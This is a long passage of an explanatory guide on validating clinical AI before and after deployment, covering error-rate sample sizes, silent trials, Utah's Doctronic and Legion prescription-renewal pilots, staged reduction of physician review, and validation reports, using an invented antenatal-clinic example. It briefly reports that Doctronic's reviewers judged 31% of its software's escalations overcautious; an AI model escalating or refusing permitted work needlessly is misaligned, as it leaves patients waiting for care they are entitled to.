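The cases have to be independent. Eight visits by one patient don't count as eight independent cases, because the assistant may repeat the same mistake at each visit. The cases also have to resemble those the assistant will handle in the clinic, because a thousand easy cases would satisfy the formula but show little about how the assistant performs on difficult ones.

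**Subgroups.** If a test of 300 women finds no errors, it excludes error rates above 1% for the whole sample. If 45 of those women needed an interpreter, it excludes only rates above about 6% for that subgroup. The assistant could therefore fail one in twenty women who need an interpreter and still make no errors in the test. Before drawing the sample, the network should name the subgroups that matter and plan to add cases from each. Santangelo and colleagues suggest setting acceptable gaps in performance by age, ethnicity, language, disability and number of previous births. The network doesn't have the resources to add 300 cases for every subgroup, so it uses 150 in each, which excludes error rates above 2% if no errors appear.

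The committee signs off on the limits, the definition of a serious error and the number of cases before anyone sees a result. Otherwise people who want the tool will be tempted to reclassify an awkward error as minor. Repeating a failed test can also produce a false pass. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test on a single attempt, but about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts on new cases. The network should record every attempt, and allow another only after someone has found and fixed a specific fault.

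Published evaluations often lack sample-size calculations. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software that analyses eye images, found them in only 22% of 131 studies.

### Testing on past local cases

The network's antenatal clinics have about 3,000 visits a month, and at roughly 60 of them the woman needs a drug started or changed. Three years of records contain about 2,160 such visits, though fewer separate women. That is enough to test an error limit of 1%, but it might not be enough for 0.2% if clinicians had to judge every case. A program can check for both errors that have the stricter limit by comparing readings with the record and searching the released proposals for forbidden drugs.

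The test should use each record as it stood at the visit. If a record includes a diagnosis added a week later, the assistant will look better than it is. The network should run the gate and the assistant together, in the versions it plans to use. Since records rarely contain the question a clinician would have typed, midwives write questions for a sample of the cases.

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a similar requirement at UW Health, an academic health system in Wisconsin. Its committee evaluates models on the health system's own production data, and clinicians check the results against suitable reference labels. The committee also considers practical measures such as the alarm rate and how many patients staff must investigate to find one true case.

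In the invented example, the program finds no missing or altered readings in 1,500 summaries and no forbidden drugs among the proposals released for 1,500 pregnant patients. The guideline look-ups return no wrong passages for 300 questions. Clinicians find one serious error in 480 drug proposals, which is within the limit, and none in the 150 extra cases for diabetes or the 150 for women who needed an interpreter. The network can find only 40 women with kidney disease.

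The recommendation "No change in treatment needed" fails validation because, among 300 women with signs of pre-eclampsia, the assistant gives it to five whom the clinicians would have sent for urgent assessment. The gate's rules should have caught these cases, but the signs appeared only in free text, and the model-based classifier missed them.

### What silent trials have found

A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on past records miss. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that reads ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage, will eventually need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, its AUC was 0.90. The team then ran a silent trial on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than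 chance, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

The team first looked for differences between the patients. The new infants were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, but adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the original images to PNG in the new ones. Converting the new images to JPEG first raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached an AUC of about 0.91 in another silent trial with 202 patients.

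The trial also shows why subgroup figures need case counts beside them. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they could assess. The 100% for girls came from only six scans of obstructed kidneys, so the true sensitivity could have been as low as 61% even if the scans were independent. For infants with swelling in both kidneys, the 100% came from a single scan. The trial's 75 scans of obstructed kidneys came from 28 children, so the overall figures were also less certain than the number of scans suggests.

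*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after its development. Good early results often didn't last when researchers tested a model prospectively or at another site, but a sharp fall in performance is not inevitable. One hospital monitored a model in real time, with its outputs hidden from clinicians, and the model remained stable even though the clinical context changed.

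Silent trials vary so much that passing one means little without details of how it was run. El Arab and colleagues report that a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found substantial differences in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance for running these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced the review, adds that measures of effectiveness varied widely. If a developer tells the network that its assistant has passed a silent trial elsewhere, the network should ask how many patients took part, who could see the outputs, and how their correctness was judged.

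Some models' outputs are easy to check. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the silent deployment covered 1,052 admissions over six months, and that each child's discharge showed the actual length of stay. A drug proposal has no such automatic answer, so the network's clinicians have to judge the hidden outputs as they judged the past cases.

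### The network's silent trial

The network runs its trial for three months. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, American ethics boards can usually give silent studies a faster review but must determine whether the software is a medical device. The network should ask its own board before starting, because the assistant will process live records even though nobody acts on its advice.

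The experiment also needs a rule for emergencies. A hidden output may point to a dangerous reading that the clinic has missed, and the network can't leave a woman untreated to protect the experiment. A nurse outside the clinic therefore checks severe readings throughout the day and calls the clinic about any that staff haven't dealt with, but she doesn't pass on the assistant's advice.

About 180 women need a drug started or changed during the silent trial. Even with no serious errors in these cases, the trial would rule out only serious-error rates above 1.7%, so it can't replace the larger test on past cases. The trial mainly checks what that earlier test couldn't. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of methods and clinical use, lists these checks: whether required inputs arrive reliably, whether the pattern of missing data changes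 in real time, and whether delays or too many alerts make the system impractical.

In the invented trial, the software has no due date at 22% of first visits because the antenatal program sends due dates to the main record overnight. The earlier test missed this because it used completed records, which contained the date but didn't show when it had arrived. The gate correctly blocks these cases, but midwives would get no help at many of the visits where they most want it. At follow-up visits, the data arrive on time and the assistant makes no serious errors.

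### Going live with every output reviewed

A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do with the outputs. When live use begins, the network therefore has an obstetric clinician check every output before the midwife sees it, including outputs the network expects to make informational later.

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive and ovarian health, recommends a pilot at this stage to find out whether clinicians understand the tool's outputs, why they override them, and what happens when something fails. It then recommends comparing patients' outcomes with those of a group treated without the tool over the same period. The network may be too small to detect a difference in rare outcomes, but it can measure how long patients wait for treatment and how often midwives need to call an obstetrician.

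The network should also plant errors in the review queue again, because the catch rate it measured in primary care was for different reviewers. How quickly it may reduce review afterwards is a separate decision.

### Duke's checkpoints

Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has a similar sequence for its algorithms. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes Duke's programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, as having four phases, with checkpoints during development and deployment. During model development, a team tests the algorithm on past data, and during silent evaluation, the algorithm runs on new cases. The last two phases are effectiveness evaluation, followed by general deployment.

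*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* compares the checkpoints to regulatory stop points and reports that Duke had 52 models in the programme when Bedoya and colleagues published the framework. At least a large academic health system can therefore do local validation on this scale.

Duke relies on a committee's judgement at each checkpoint. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI that changes after release, uses numerical thresholds to choose between approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. Thresholds are harder for an enthusiastic department to argue against, but a committee can notice a problem that nobody thought to measure. The network uses both, so an output that misses any threshold fails automatically, and one that meets them all still needs the committee's approval.

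### The decision on obstetrics

After the full-review period, in which the limits hold, the committee decides on each output separately.

| Output in the antenatal clinics | Main result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dated list of readings | No reading missing or altered in 1,500 summaries | Informational |
| Quotation from the obstetric guideline, with a link | No wrong passage in 300 questions | Informational |
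| Drug proposal for chronic hypertension at a follow-up visit | One serious error in 480 cases | Review-required, by an obstetric clinician |
| Drug proposal at a first visit | Due date missing at 22% of live visits | Blocked until the network fixes the data feed and repeats the silent trial |
| Drug proposal for a woman with kidney disease | No serious error, but only 40 cases | Blocked |
| "No change in treatment needed" | Five dangerous answers for 300 women with signs of pre-eclampsia | Blocked |
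| Any drug advice at 160/110 or above | Outside the intended use | Blocked, with an immediate call to the obstetric team |

The head of obstetrics gets less than she asked for. She may reasonably object to the decision on kidney disease, since the assistant made no serious errors among women with that condition. But 40 cases without a serious error are compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 7%, and these women are at particular risk from a wrong drug or dose. The committee can reconsider when it has 150 cases.

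She has a stronger objection to blocking "no change in treatment needed". Most women at a routine visit need no change, so midwives lose the answer they would use most often. The five failures occurred because the software didn't recognise warning signs. Until the classifier can find those signs in free text, the software would still release the same dangerous answers if the committee allowed "no change" only for women without them.

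### Conditions too rare for a large sample

Suppose only four women with a kidney transplant attended the antenatal clinics in three years. The 3/*n* shortcut is too crude for so few cases, but an exact calculation shows that four cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of 53%. At that rate of attendance, collecting 300 cases would take more than 200 years.

*An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* (Alshreef, 2026) addresses the same problem in oncology, defining a rare cancer as one with fewer than 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. A model trained on common breast cancers may do well overall and still fail on a rare type, because the rare cases barely affect its average score. Alshreef therefore recommends reporting results separately for each subtype wherever possible, with the number of cases and a range of uncertainty.

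If the network pooled women with transplants, lupus and rare heart defects to reach 300 cases, a good average could hide a failure in one of these groups, as it can across specialties.

When no independent set of patients exists, Alshreef suggests several substitutes:

- testing on later cases from the same hospital
- forming a consortium and testing the model on each hospital in turn after developing it on the others
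- running the model silently as new cases arrive
- following results in a registry

None of these is as strong as a fully independent test. The consortium is probably the most useful for the network, because it would gather transplant cases faster than any one hospital could. Since the network isn't training a model, the hospitals could test the same version of the assistant and report their results separately.

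Software can also generate artificial cases, but Alshreef accepts these only to aid development and simulation. They may look realistic but misrepresent the disease. A few invented transplant cases could still be useful to the network, because one dangerous answer would justify keeping the output blocked. Correct answers to all of them would be little evidence of how often the assistant errs with real patients.

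The framework is one author's proposal, and its recommendations haven't been tested together. It describes a suitably modest role for AI in the near future. AI may help clinicians find similar cases, organise evidence and refer patients to experts, while the clinicians remain responsible for the decision. Similarly, the network could let the assistant show a transplant guideline and the specialist team's phone number, but block its drug proposals.

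### The cost of local validation

Judging the drug proposals and treatment advice on past cases takes about 200 hours of clinicians' time. This estimate assumes 1,120 cases, two clinicians spending 5 minutes each per case, and a third clinician for the cases on which they disagree. It excludes the IT work and the silent trial. Some of the work will recur, because Santangelo and colleagues recommend validating again after each material update or change in patients or equipment.

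The argument for local validation is that evidence from elsewhere often doesn't show how a tool will work at a particular hospital. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of local evidence of performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in current practice, and proposes silent trials to produce that evidence. The Toronto team couldn't have learned about its file format from another hospital's results. Published evidence may also be thin or come from interested parties. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no peer-reviewed evidence for 7 of the 36 eye-imaging products it examined, and only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer.

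The main objection is that small hospitals can't do this, which is true of the full procedure. A hospital with 250 antenatal visits a month would see about five women a month who need a drug started or changed, so collecting 480 cases would take eight years, whatever its budget. El Arab and colleagues report that hospitals differ substantially in how they evaluate and monitor AI. In an NHS study they cite, staffing, contracts, data links and project management all limited what hospitals could do. Requiring every hospital to run the full test could leave small ones without useful tools, or encourage them to report tests they hadn't run.

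Some large health systems also limit what they review. The UW Health committee doesn't necessarily review AI inside an FDA-approved device if the health system can't modify it and its performance is already well understood. This exception is reasonable for a narrow, well-studied device, but a language model assistant with many possible outputs wouldn't qualify.

Hospitals could share the validation work that doesn't depend on local conditions. Santangelo and colleagues suggest that independent test datasets and incident registries could reduce duplicated evaluation and make failures visible across institutions. A group of hospitals, or an outside evaluator they pay jointly, could test each version of the assistant on thousands of cases and publish its rate of rare errors. The evaluator would need to keep its test cases hidden from the developer and shouldn't depend on the developer for its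 income. But it couldn't check whether due dates arrive on time in a particular clinic.

A small hospital can check that itself with far fewer cases, because local faults tend to be frequent. If a fault affects 10% of patients, 30 cases have about a 96% chance of including at least one. For a fault that affects 5%, the hospital needs about 60 cases for a similar chance. A silent trial of that size would almost certainly have exposed a model that flagged every kidney, though it couldn't measure a 0.2% error rate.

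The shared test is meant to find rare errors, while each hospital checks for common faults in its own data and workflow. Judging 60 cases takes two clinicians about ten hours in total. A hospital that can't spare that time is unlikely to have enough staff to review the assistant's proposals after it goes live.

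## Reducing review in stages: Utah's pilots

In the antenatal clinics, midwives may now see dated readings and guideline quotations before an obstetric clinician has approved them. The network could still have a clinician read every one of these outputs the same afternoon, then cut back to a sample if errors stay rare.

Utah has written a similar sequence into its agreements with companies whose software renews prescriptions. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, physicians review every renewal after the software has sent it, and eventually they review only a sample. The network doesn't plan to take its drug proposals that far, because its policy classifies them as review-required, but the way Utah set up its phases is still useful to anyone deciding when to reduce review.

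### The Doctronic agreement

To grant such an agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* has signatures dated October 23 and 24, 2025. It runs for 12 months, so the first term ends in late October 2026, and Doctronic can request one extension of up to a year. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement early for any reason. The state gives up some of its enforcement powers, but patients can still sue.

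A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the details with her record at Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug still works. The software passes the case to a physician if it looks complicated or the record shows a newer dose. The pharmacist can see that AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. This is a useful extra check because the pharmacist doesn't work for Doctronic.

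Schedule B, the company's safety plan attached to the agreement, has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, the escalated cases each quarter, and the whole system once a year.

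### Doctronic and Legion Health

Utah's second agreement of this kind is with Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes as narrower than the one with Doctronic, is also more specific about what counts as success.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Renewals of 192 common drugs, for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure | Renewals of maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety |
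| Exclusions | New prescriptions, changes to treatment, controlled substances | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics |
| What sends a case to a human | Conflicting information, clinical complexity, possible complications from the drug, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, or a request from the patient |
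| Review before release | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure | Above 98% in the first phase and above 99% in the second |

Legion's hard stops are easier to test than Doctronic's. A tester can enter a fictional pregnant patient and see whether the software stops, but two testers may disagree about whether a case is "complex". Pregnancy is a surprising omission from Doctronic's triggers, because its formulary includes lisinopril and losartan, which can harm a fetus. The software's questions about new medical events may well reveal a pregnancy, but the network would still want pregnancy listed explicitly.

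Schedule B lists the measures for Doctronic's pilot but sets no pass marks, and it names no one who must approve the move from one phase to the next. In the first phase, the company reports how many requests the software approves, how often physicians agree, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. In the second phase, it also reports how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before the second phase can begin, and that the Office can modify or cancel the pilot. Without pass marks, however, Doctronic and the board can't know in advance what result would be good enough.

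Legion's thresholds fix that problem, but they count every disagreement equally, however serious. An agreement rate above 98% allows four disagreements in 250 cases, and a rate above 99% allows nine in 1,000. Four missed cases of mania would therefore meet the first threshold, just as four requests for a missing laboratory result would. A committee that copied these thresholds should add a separate limit for disagreements that could have led to serious harm.

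Utah has since approved more companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state also had pilots with Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### Which 250 cases?

Published accounts disagree about the Doctronic phases. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, as did *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. Under Schedule B, however, the first phase covers the first 250 patients, whatever drug they take.

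The formulary sorts its 192 drugs into nine classes, so the per-class rule would require 2,250 reviews before the software could renew drugs in all of them without prior approval. Per-class review matters most for the small, dangerous classes. For example, only five of the drugs prevent blood clots. If patients' requests were spread evenly across the formulary, about seven of every 250 patients would be taking one of them. Even if all seven renewals were free of serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 35%.

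The sources also conflict about the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, whereas Schedule B requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The Department of Commerce's letter to the board fits Schedule B better, because it describes clinicians reviewing prescriptions soon after the software issues them.

The signed agreement is the best authority on both points, but its terms may have changed since, because the Office's director can amend Schedule B in writing after consulting the licensing division. A hospital can avoid this confusion by stating what it counts (patients, requests or drug proposals) and whether each drug group needs its own total.

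### Doctronic's first five months

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed these cases. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it.

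The 97% figure overstates agreement because the second physician saw only the cases the first had objected to, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If the second physician had also read the 91 of every 100 renewals that the first approved, and had objected to five of them, both physicians would have approved only 86, although at least one would still have approved 97.

Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% threshold, but the threshold is more likely to be the problem than Doctronic's software. Doctronic's reviewers reportedly agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other, so a second physician might also fail a 98% test. The software also handles many more drugs than Legion's, and a physician who asks for a laboratory result hasn't shown that the renewal was wrong. If Legion reports 99% agreement, the state should ask how the company defined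 agreement and how much its reviewers could see.

Doctronic's own physicians supplied these figures from a small sample, and Fierce Healthcare did not report the number of cases. The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after the partnership began, so under Schedule B the results should cover no more than 250 patients, unless the state extended the phase. If there were 250 requests and 180 recommendations to renew, the true rate of first-reviewer agreement could plausibly be between 86% and 94%. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

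After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between its software and its physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The grades are more informative than the lack of incidents, because physicians were approving every renewal and could have caught the software's errors before they reached patients. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found weaknesses, although the Office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The Office didn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

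In its proposal, Doctronic cited an earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Two of the company's co-founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal often depends on how a patient's kidneys or blood pressure have changed since the last check. The 91% agreement on renewals is lower than the urgent-care figure. The two studies measured different things, but the 91% figure is the relevant one for renewals.

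### What 250 and 1,000 cases can show

If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the 3/*n* rule from the antenatal validation puts the upper limit on the true rate of serious errors at 1.2%. With 1,000 cases, the limit falls to 0.3%. These limits assume that every case tests the dangerous decision and that reviewers notice every error.

Both assumptions are too optimistic. If the software recommends renewal in 72% of cases, only 180 of the 250 cases could contain a harmful renewal. If reviewers also miss 30% of serious errors, as the network assumed for its own queue, the same clean record is even weaker evidence of safety.

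| Highest true error rate compatible with no serious errors found | 250 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every case counts, and reviewers miss nothing | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Only the 72% that end in a renewal count | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Reviewers also miss 30% of serious errors | 2.4% | 0.6% |

A pilot with 1,000 clean cases couldn't rule out a serious error rate of 0.6%, which would mean 600 serious errors in 100,000 prescription renewals. Doctronic's actual rate may be far lower. Its co-founder Dr. Adam Oskowitz has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. A pilot of this size couldn't support even a much more modest claim without a comparison group.

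The phases are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the software misread the dose on 2% of labels, the first 250 requests would almost certainly include at least one such error. But most of the reasons for Legion's hard stops are rare. Suppose one request in 500 comes from a patient who is becoming manic. The first 250 requests would have only about a 39% chance of including such a patient, so Legion could pass the first phase without testing its stop for mania. The company needs to test that stop with invented patients, many of them designed so that their mania is hard to recognise.

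Sampling in the third phase finds even less. If software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month with a serious error in 0.5% of them, it makes ten serious errors a month. A physician who reviews a random 5% of renewals has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and reviewing 10% raises the chance to about 65%. Either way, at least nine of the ten errors go unreviewed on average. The state can use a monthly sample to detect that the software has become much worse, but sampling won't protect many individual patients.

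The order of the phases matters because once review comes after release, the harm a reviewer can prevent depends on how quickly she gets to the file. If she finds an unsuitable allergy tablet a day later, a phone call will usually deal with it, but a blood thinner given to someone who has started bleeding could kill the patient before anybody opens the file. However high the agreement rate, the network should move outputs to review after release only if a mistake could still be reversed when the reviewer finds it.

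### The medical board's objection

In its April letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disputed that prescription renewals are routine. A clinician who renews a prescription may need to change the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that assessment, the board wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

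The Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. It also criticised the board for acting outside a public meeting. But it invited board members to review the data and future proposals, and the Office has since set up a joint working group with them.

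The state had the better argument about immediate danger. Because a physician was approving every renewal, suspending the pilot would have protected few patients and ended the collection of data that both sides needed. But the state didn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which nobody has to assess the patient before she gets the drug. Doctronic's own reviewers gave that objection some support when they asked for laboratory results. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight.

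Supporters of the pilot have a good case too, because patients also come to harm when they run out of tablets. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argues that the usual way of getting a refill is often less careful than critics assume, because covering physicians approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone.

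The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Doctronic also treats chronic disease, where a full medical record helps most. A fair test would compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and count both harmful renewals and days without medication.

### Changes to the drugs and the records

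Clinical experts had recommended removing several drugs from the formulary before launch, and Doctronic removed them. In the memorandum, written in May after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, the Office proposed further changes:

- **Flecainide**, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list, along with any similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before every refill. Any worrying answer should send the case to a physician. The first fill should last only 30 days, with a physician visit at about 90 days.
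- **Prednisone and methylprednisolone**, which are steroids, should never be renewed automatically as a short tapering course. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and then every three months.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, should require a recent blood test and a physician visit at 90 days.

The state later told the board that one drug, presumably flecainide, had come off the formulary. These proposals are closer to a policy gate than the original agreement was, because they attach different conditions to different drugs. Having them before launch would have been better, but the first phase gave the state time to add them while physicians were still approving everything.

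The Office was less strict about medical records. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or arrange a free telehealth visit. It instead recommended that the company only encourage patients to accept one of these and note why any declined, mainly because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a full record mattered most.

That reason is weak because the formulary still includes metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone, and clinicians commonly use blood tests to monitor patients on all three. The memorandum itself lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin. Requiring a recent test for every patient would exclude people with no previous provider, but the state could require one only for particular drugs, as it proposed for chlorthalidone.

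The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the software, but Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company would bear the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally has.

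### Scope creep

Mello's other concern, that a vendor may change an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received, applies to Doctronic's plans. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to cover more drugs once it has shown the system is safe, and mentioned diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, which include several weight-loss injections. Oskowitz said the company could tune the software to approve more renewals, since reviewers had judged 31% of its clinical escalations overcautious.

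Both changes would weaken the evidence from the first phase. Results for tablets don't show how the software would handle injections. Tuning is riskier because it leaves the formulary the same, which makes the change harder to see. If Doctronic lowers the threshold for approval, the software will renew prescriptions in the borderline cases it used to send to physicians, and the earlier reviews contain no approvals of that kind. The state is at least in no hurry. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

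Doctronic can't renew drugs outside the formulary, and the Office must approve any amendment to Schedule B in writing. But the agreement doesn't say how many new cases a change requires. A sensible rule would start any new drug group in the first phase and return borderline cases to that phase after each change to the approval threshold. Mello is now on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, so she is in a good position to argue for such a rule.

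### What companies must report

Utah's reporting rules are stronger than the Doctronic phases in one important respect. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies send the Office data every month, and the Office expects a public report or announcement every quarter. At a minimum, the public version should include:

- the current phase
- the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it
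- how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other
- a general description of the cases in which they disagreed with the AI

The comparison with human disagreement helps readers interpret the agreement rate, as it did in the antenatal validation. The dates and triggering results make it harder for a company to move quietly to a phase with less review and justify the decision later.

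But the minimum list omits the number of cases, which is needed to apply the 3/*n* rule. It also omits who employs the reviewers and which version of the software they reviewed. The network can copy Utah's list and add these three items with almost no extra work.

The state has also tightened its pre-launch review. Applicants must now let the Office test their product and submit a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more. Outside reviewers, including members of the relevant boards, read the proposal. If the Office had followed this process for Doctronic, the medical board would have heard about the pilot much earlier.

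### Reducing review in the antenatal clinics

The network follows Utah's sequence but sets its own conditions. A program can compare every reading in the dated list with the record indefinitely, so the list doesn't need sampling. For guideline quotations, a clinician reads each of the first 300 after release on the same day. If she finds no wrong passages, the governance committee may reduce the check to 60 a month. The obstetric lead can request this change but can't approve it. If a fault affects 5% of quotations, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of detecting it.

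The head of obstetrics will probably ask to relax the approval of drug proposals as well, especially if her clinicians agree with nearly all of them. Utah's plan would let a company do so after 250 cases. The network's limit for the most serious errors is 0.2%, so the network would need 1,500 proposals without such an error, even if reviewers missed nothing. Only about 60 antenatal patients a month need a drug started or changed, so collecting 1,500 cases would take more than two years, and the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model before then. The network therefore still requires a clinician to approve every drug proposal.

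## Validation reports, change control and rollback plans

The network's decisions about the antenatal clinics apply only to the software it tested, and many of the people who must follow them weren't on the committee. A midwife who finds the assistant behaving oddly on a Sunday needs to know what it is allowed to do and who can switch it off. The network therefore needs a validation report and a rollback plan before the clinics start using the assistant. It also needs a change-control procedure, because a software update can immediately make both documents inaccurate.

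### What the validation report contains

Each field in the report should support a decision, and the network can drop any field that doesn't. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) proposes a similar document for AI that interprets heart tests, with fields that include the approved population, the model version, the remaining uncertainty and the extra work the tool is likely to create. The proposal is one surgeon's viewpoint, and it includes a worked example but has not been tested in a trial. The field for extra work is still worth copying, because a sound tool can fail in a clinic that has nobody to act on its output.

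The network's report for the antenatal clinics fits on a page. The version numbers and dates are invented, like the results.

| Field | Entry for the antenatal clinics | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Obstetricians and midwives, at routine visits, for pregnant adults with diagnosed chronic hypertension | Which cases the gate accepts |
| Software version | Assistant 4.2, its instructions of March 2, guideline collection of March 1, gate policy 11, classifier 3 | Whether a later change has made the report out of date |
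| Cases | 1,500 summaries, 300 guideline questions and 480 drug proposals from past visits, then a three-month silent trial | How low an error rate the network can claim |
| Exclusions | Labour, the weeks after birth, signs of pre-eclampsia, readings of 160/110 or above | What the gate must block |
| Reference standard | Two obstetric clinicians who couldn't see the assistant's answers, and a third for disagreements | Whether other obstetricians should trust the results |
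| Results by subgroup | No serious errors in 150 women with diabetes or 150 who needed an interpreter (true rate could be 2%), or in 40 with kidney disease (7%) | Which patients to leave out for now |
| Serious errors | One proposal of labetalol for a woman with asthma, and five answers of "no change" for women with signs of pre-eclampsia | What to fix, and what reviewers should look for |
| Expected workload | At most about 60 drug proposals a month | Whether the clinics have enough reviewers |
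| Permitted classes | Informational: dated readings and guideline quotations. Review-required: drug proposals at follow-up visits. Blocked: everything else | What the software enforces |
| Expiry date | 12 months after approval, or the first change that requires retesting | When the approval ends |

The report describes each serious error separately because a reviewer can't learn what to look for from a rate of one in 480. In the labetalol case, the woman's asthma appeared only in a scanned letter from another hospital, so neither the assistant nor the gate had that information. The network now shows the reviewer a question about asthma beside every labetalol proposal. If the same error happens again, the committee will know that this fix didn't work.

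The gate itself should enforce the approval's expiry date. It can warn the obstetric lead 60 days ahead and block the outputs on that date if nobody has renewed the approval. Committees are busy and will probably miss a date that exists only in a document.

The report should also record objections, such as the head of obstetrics' objection to blocking drug proposals for women with kidney disease, so that next year's committee knows which decisions to revisit.

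### The hazard log and safety case in England

English health organisations had a standard for documents of this kind, DCB0160, long before they had language models. It covers the deployment, use, maintenance and decommissioning of health IT, and its current version took effect in July 2018, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, explains that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each organisation that deploys the product has to assess it again in its own setting. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out the assessment.

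The hazard log lists the ways the system could contribute to harm. The safety case is the argument, with evidence, that the remaining risks are acceptable, and a shorter safety case report summarises it. The network isn't in England, but it can use the same format. One entry in its log might read as follows.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A clinician raises the dose of an ACE inhibitor for a woman in early pregnancy |
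| Cause | The pregnancy field is empty or out of date |
| Possible harm | Damage to the baby's kidneys |
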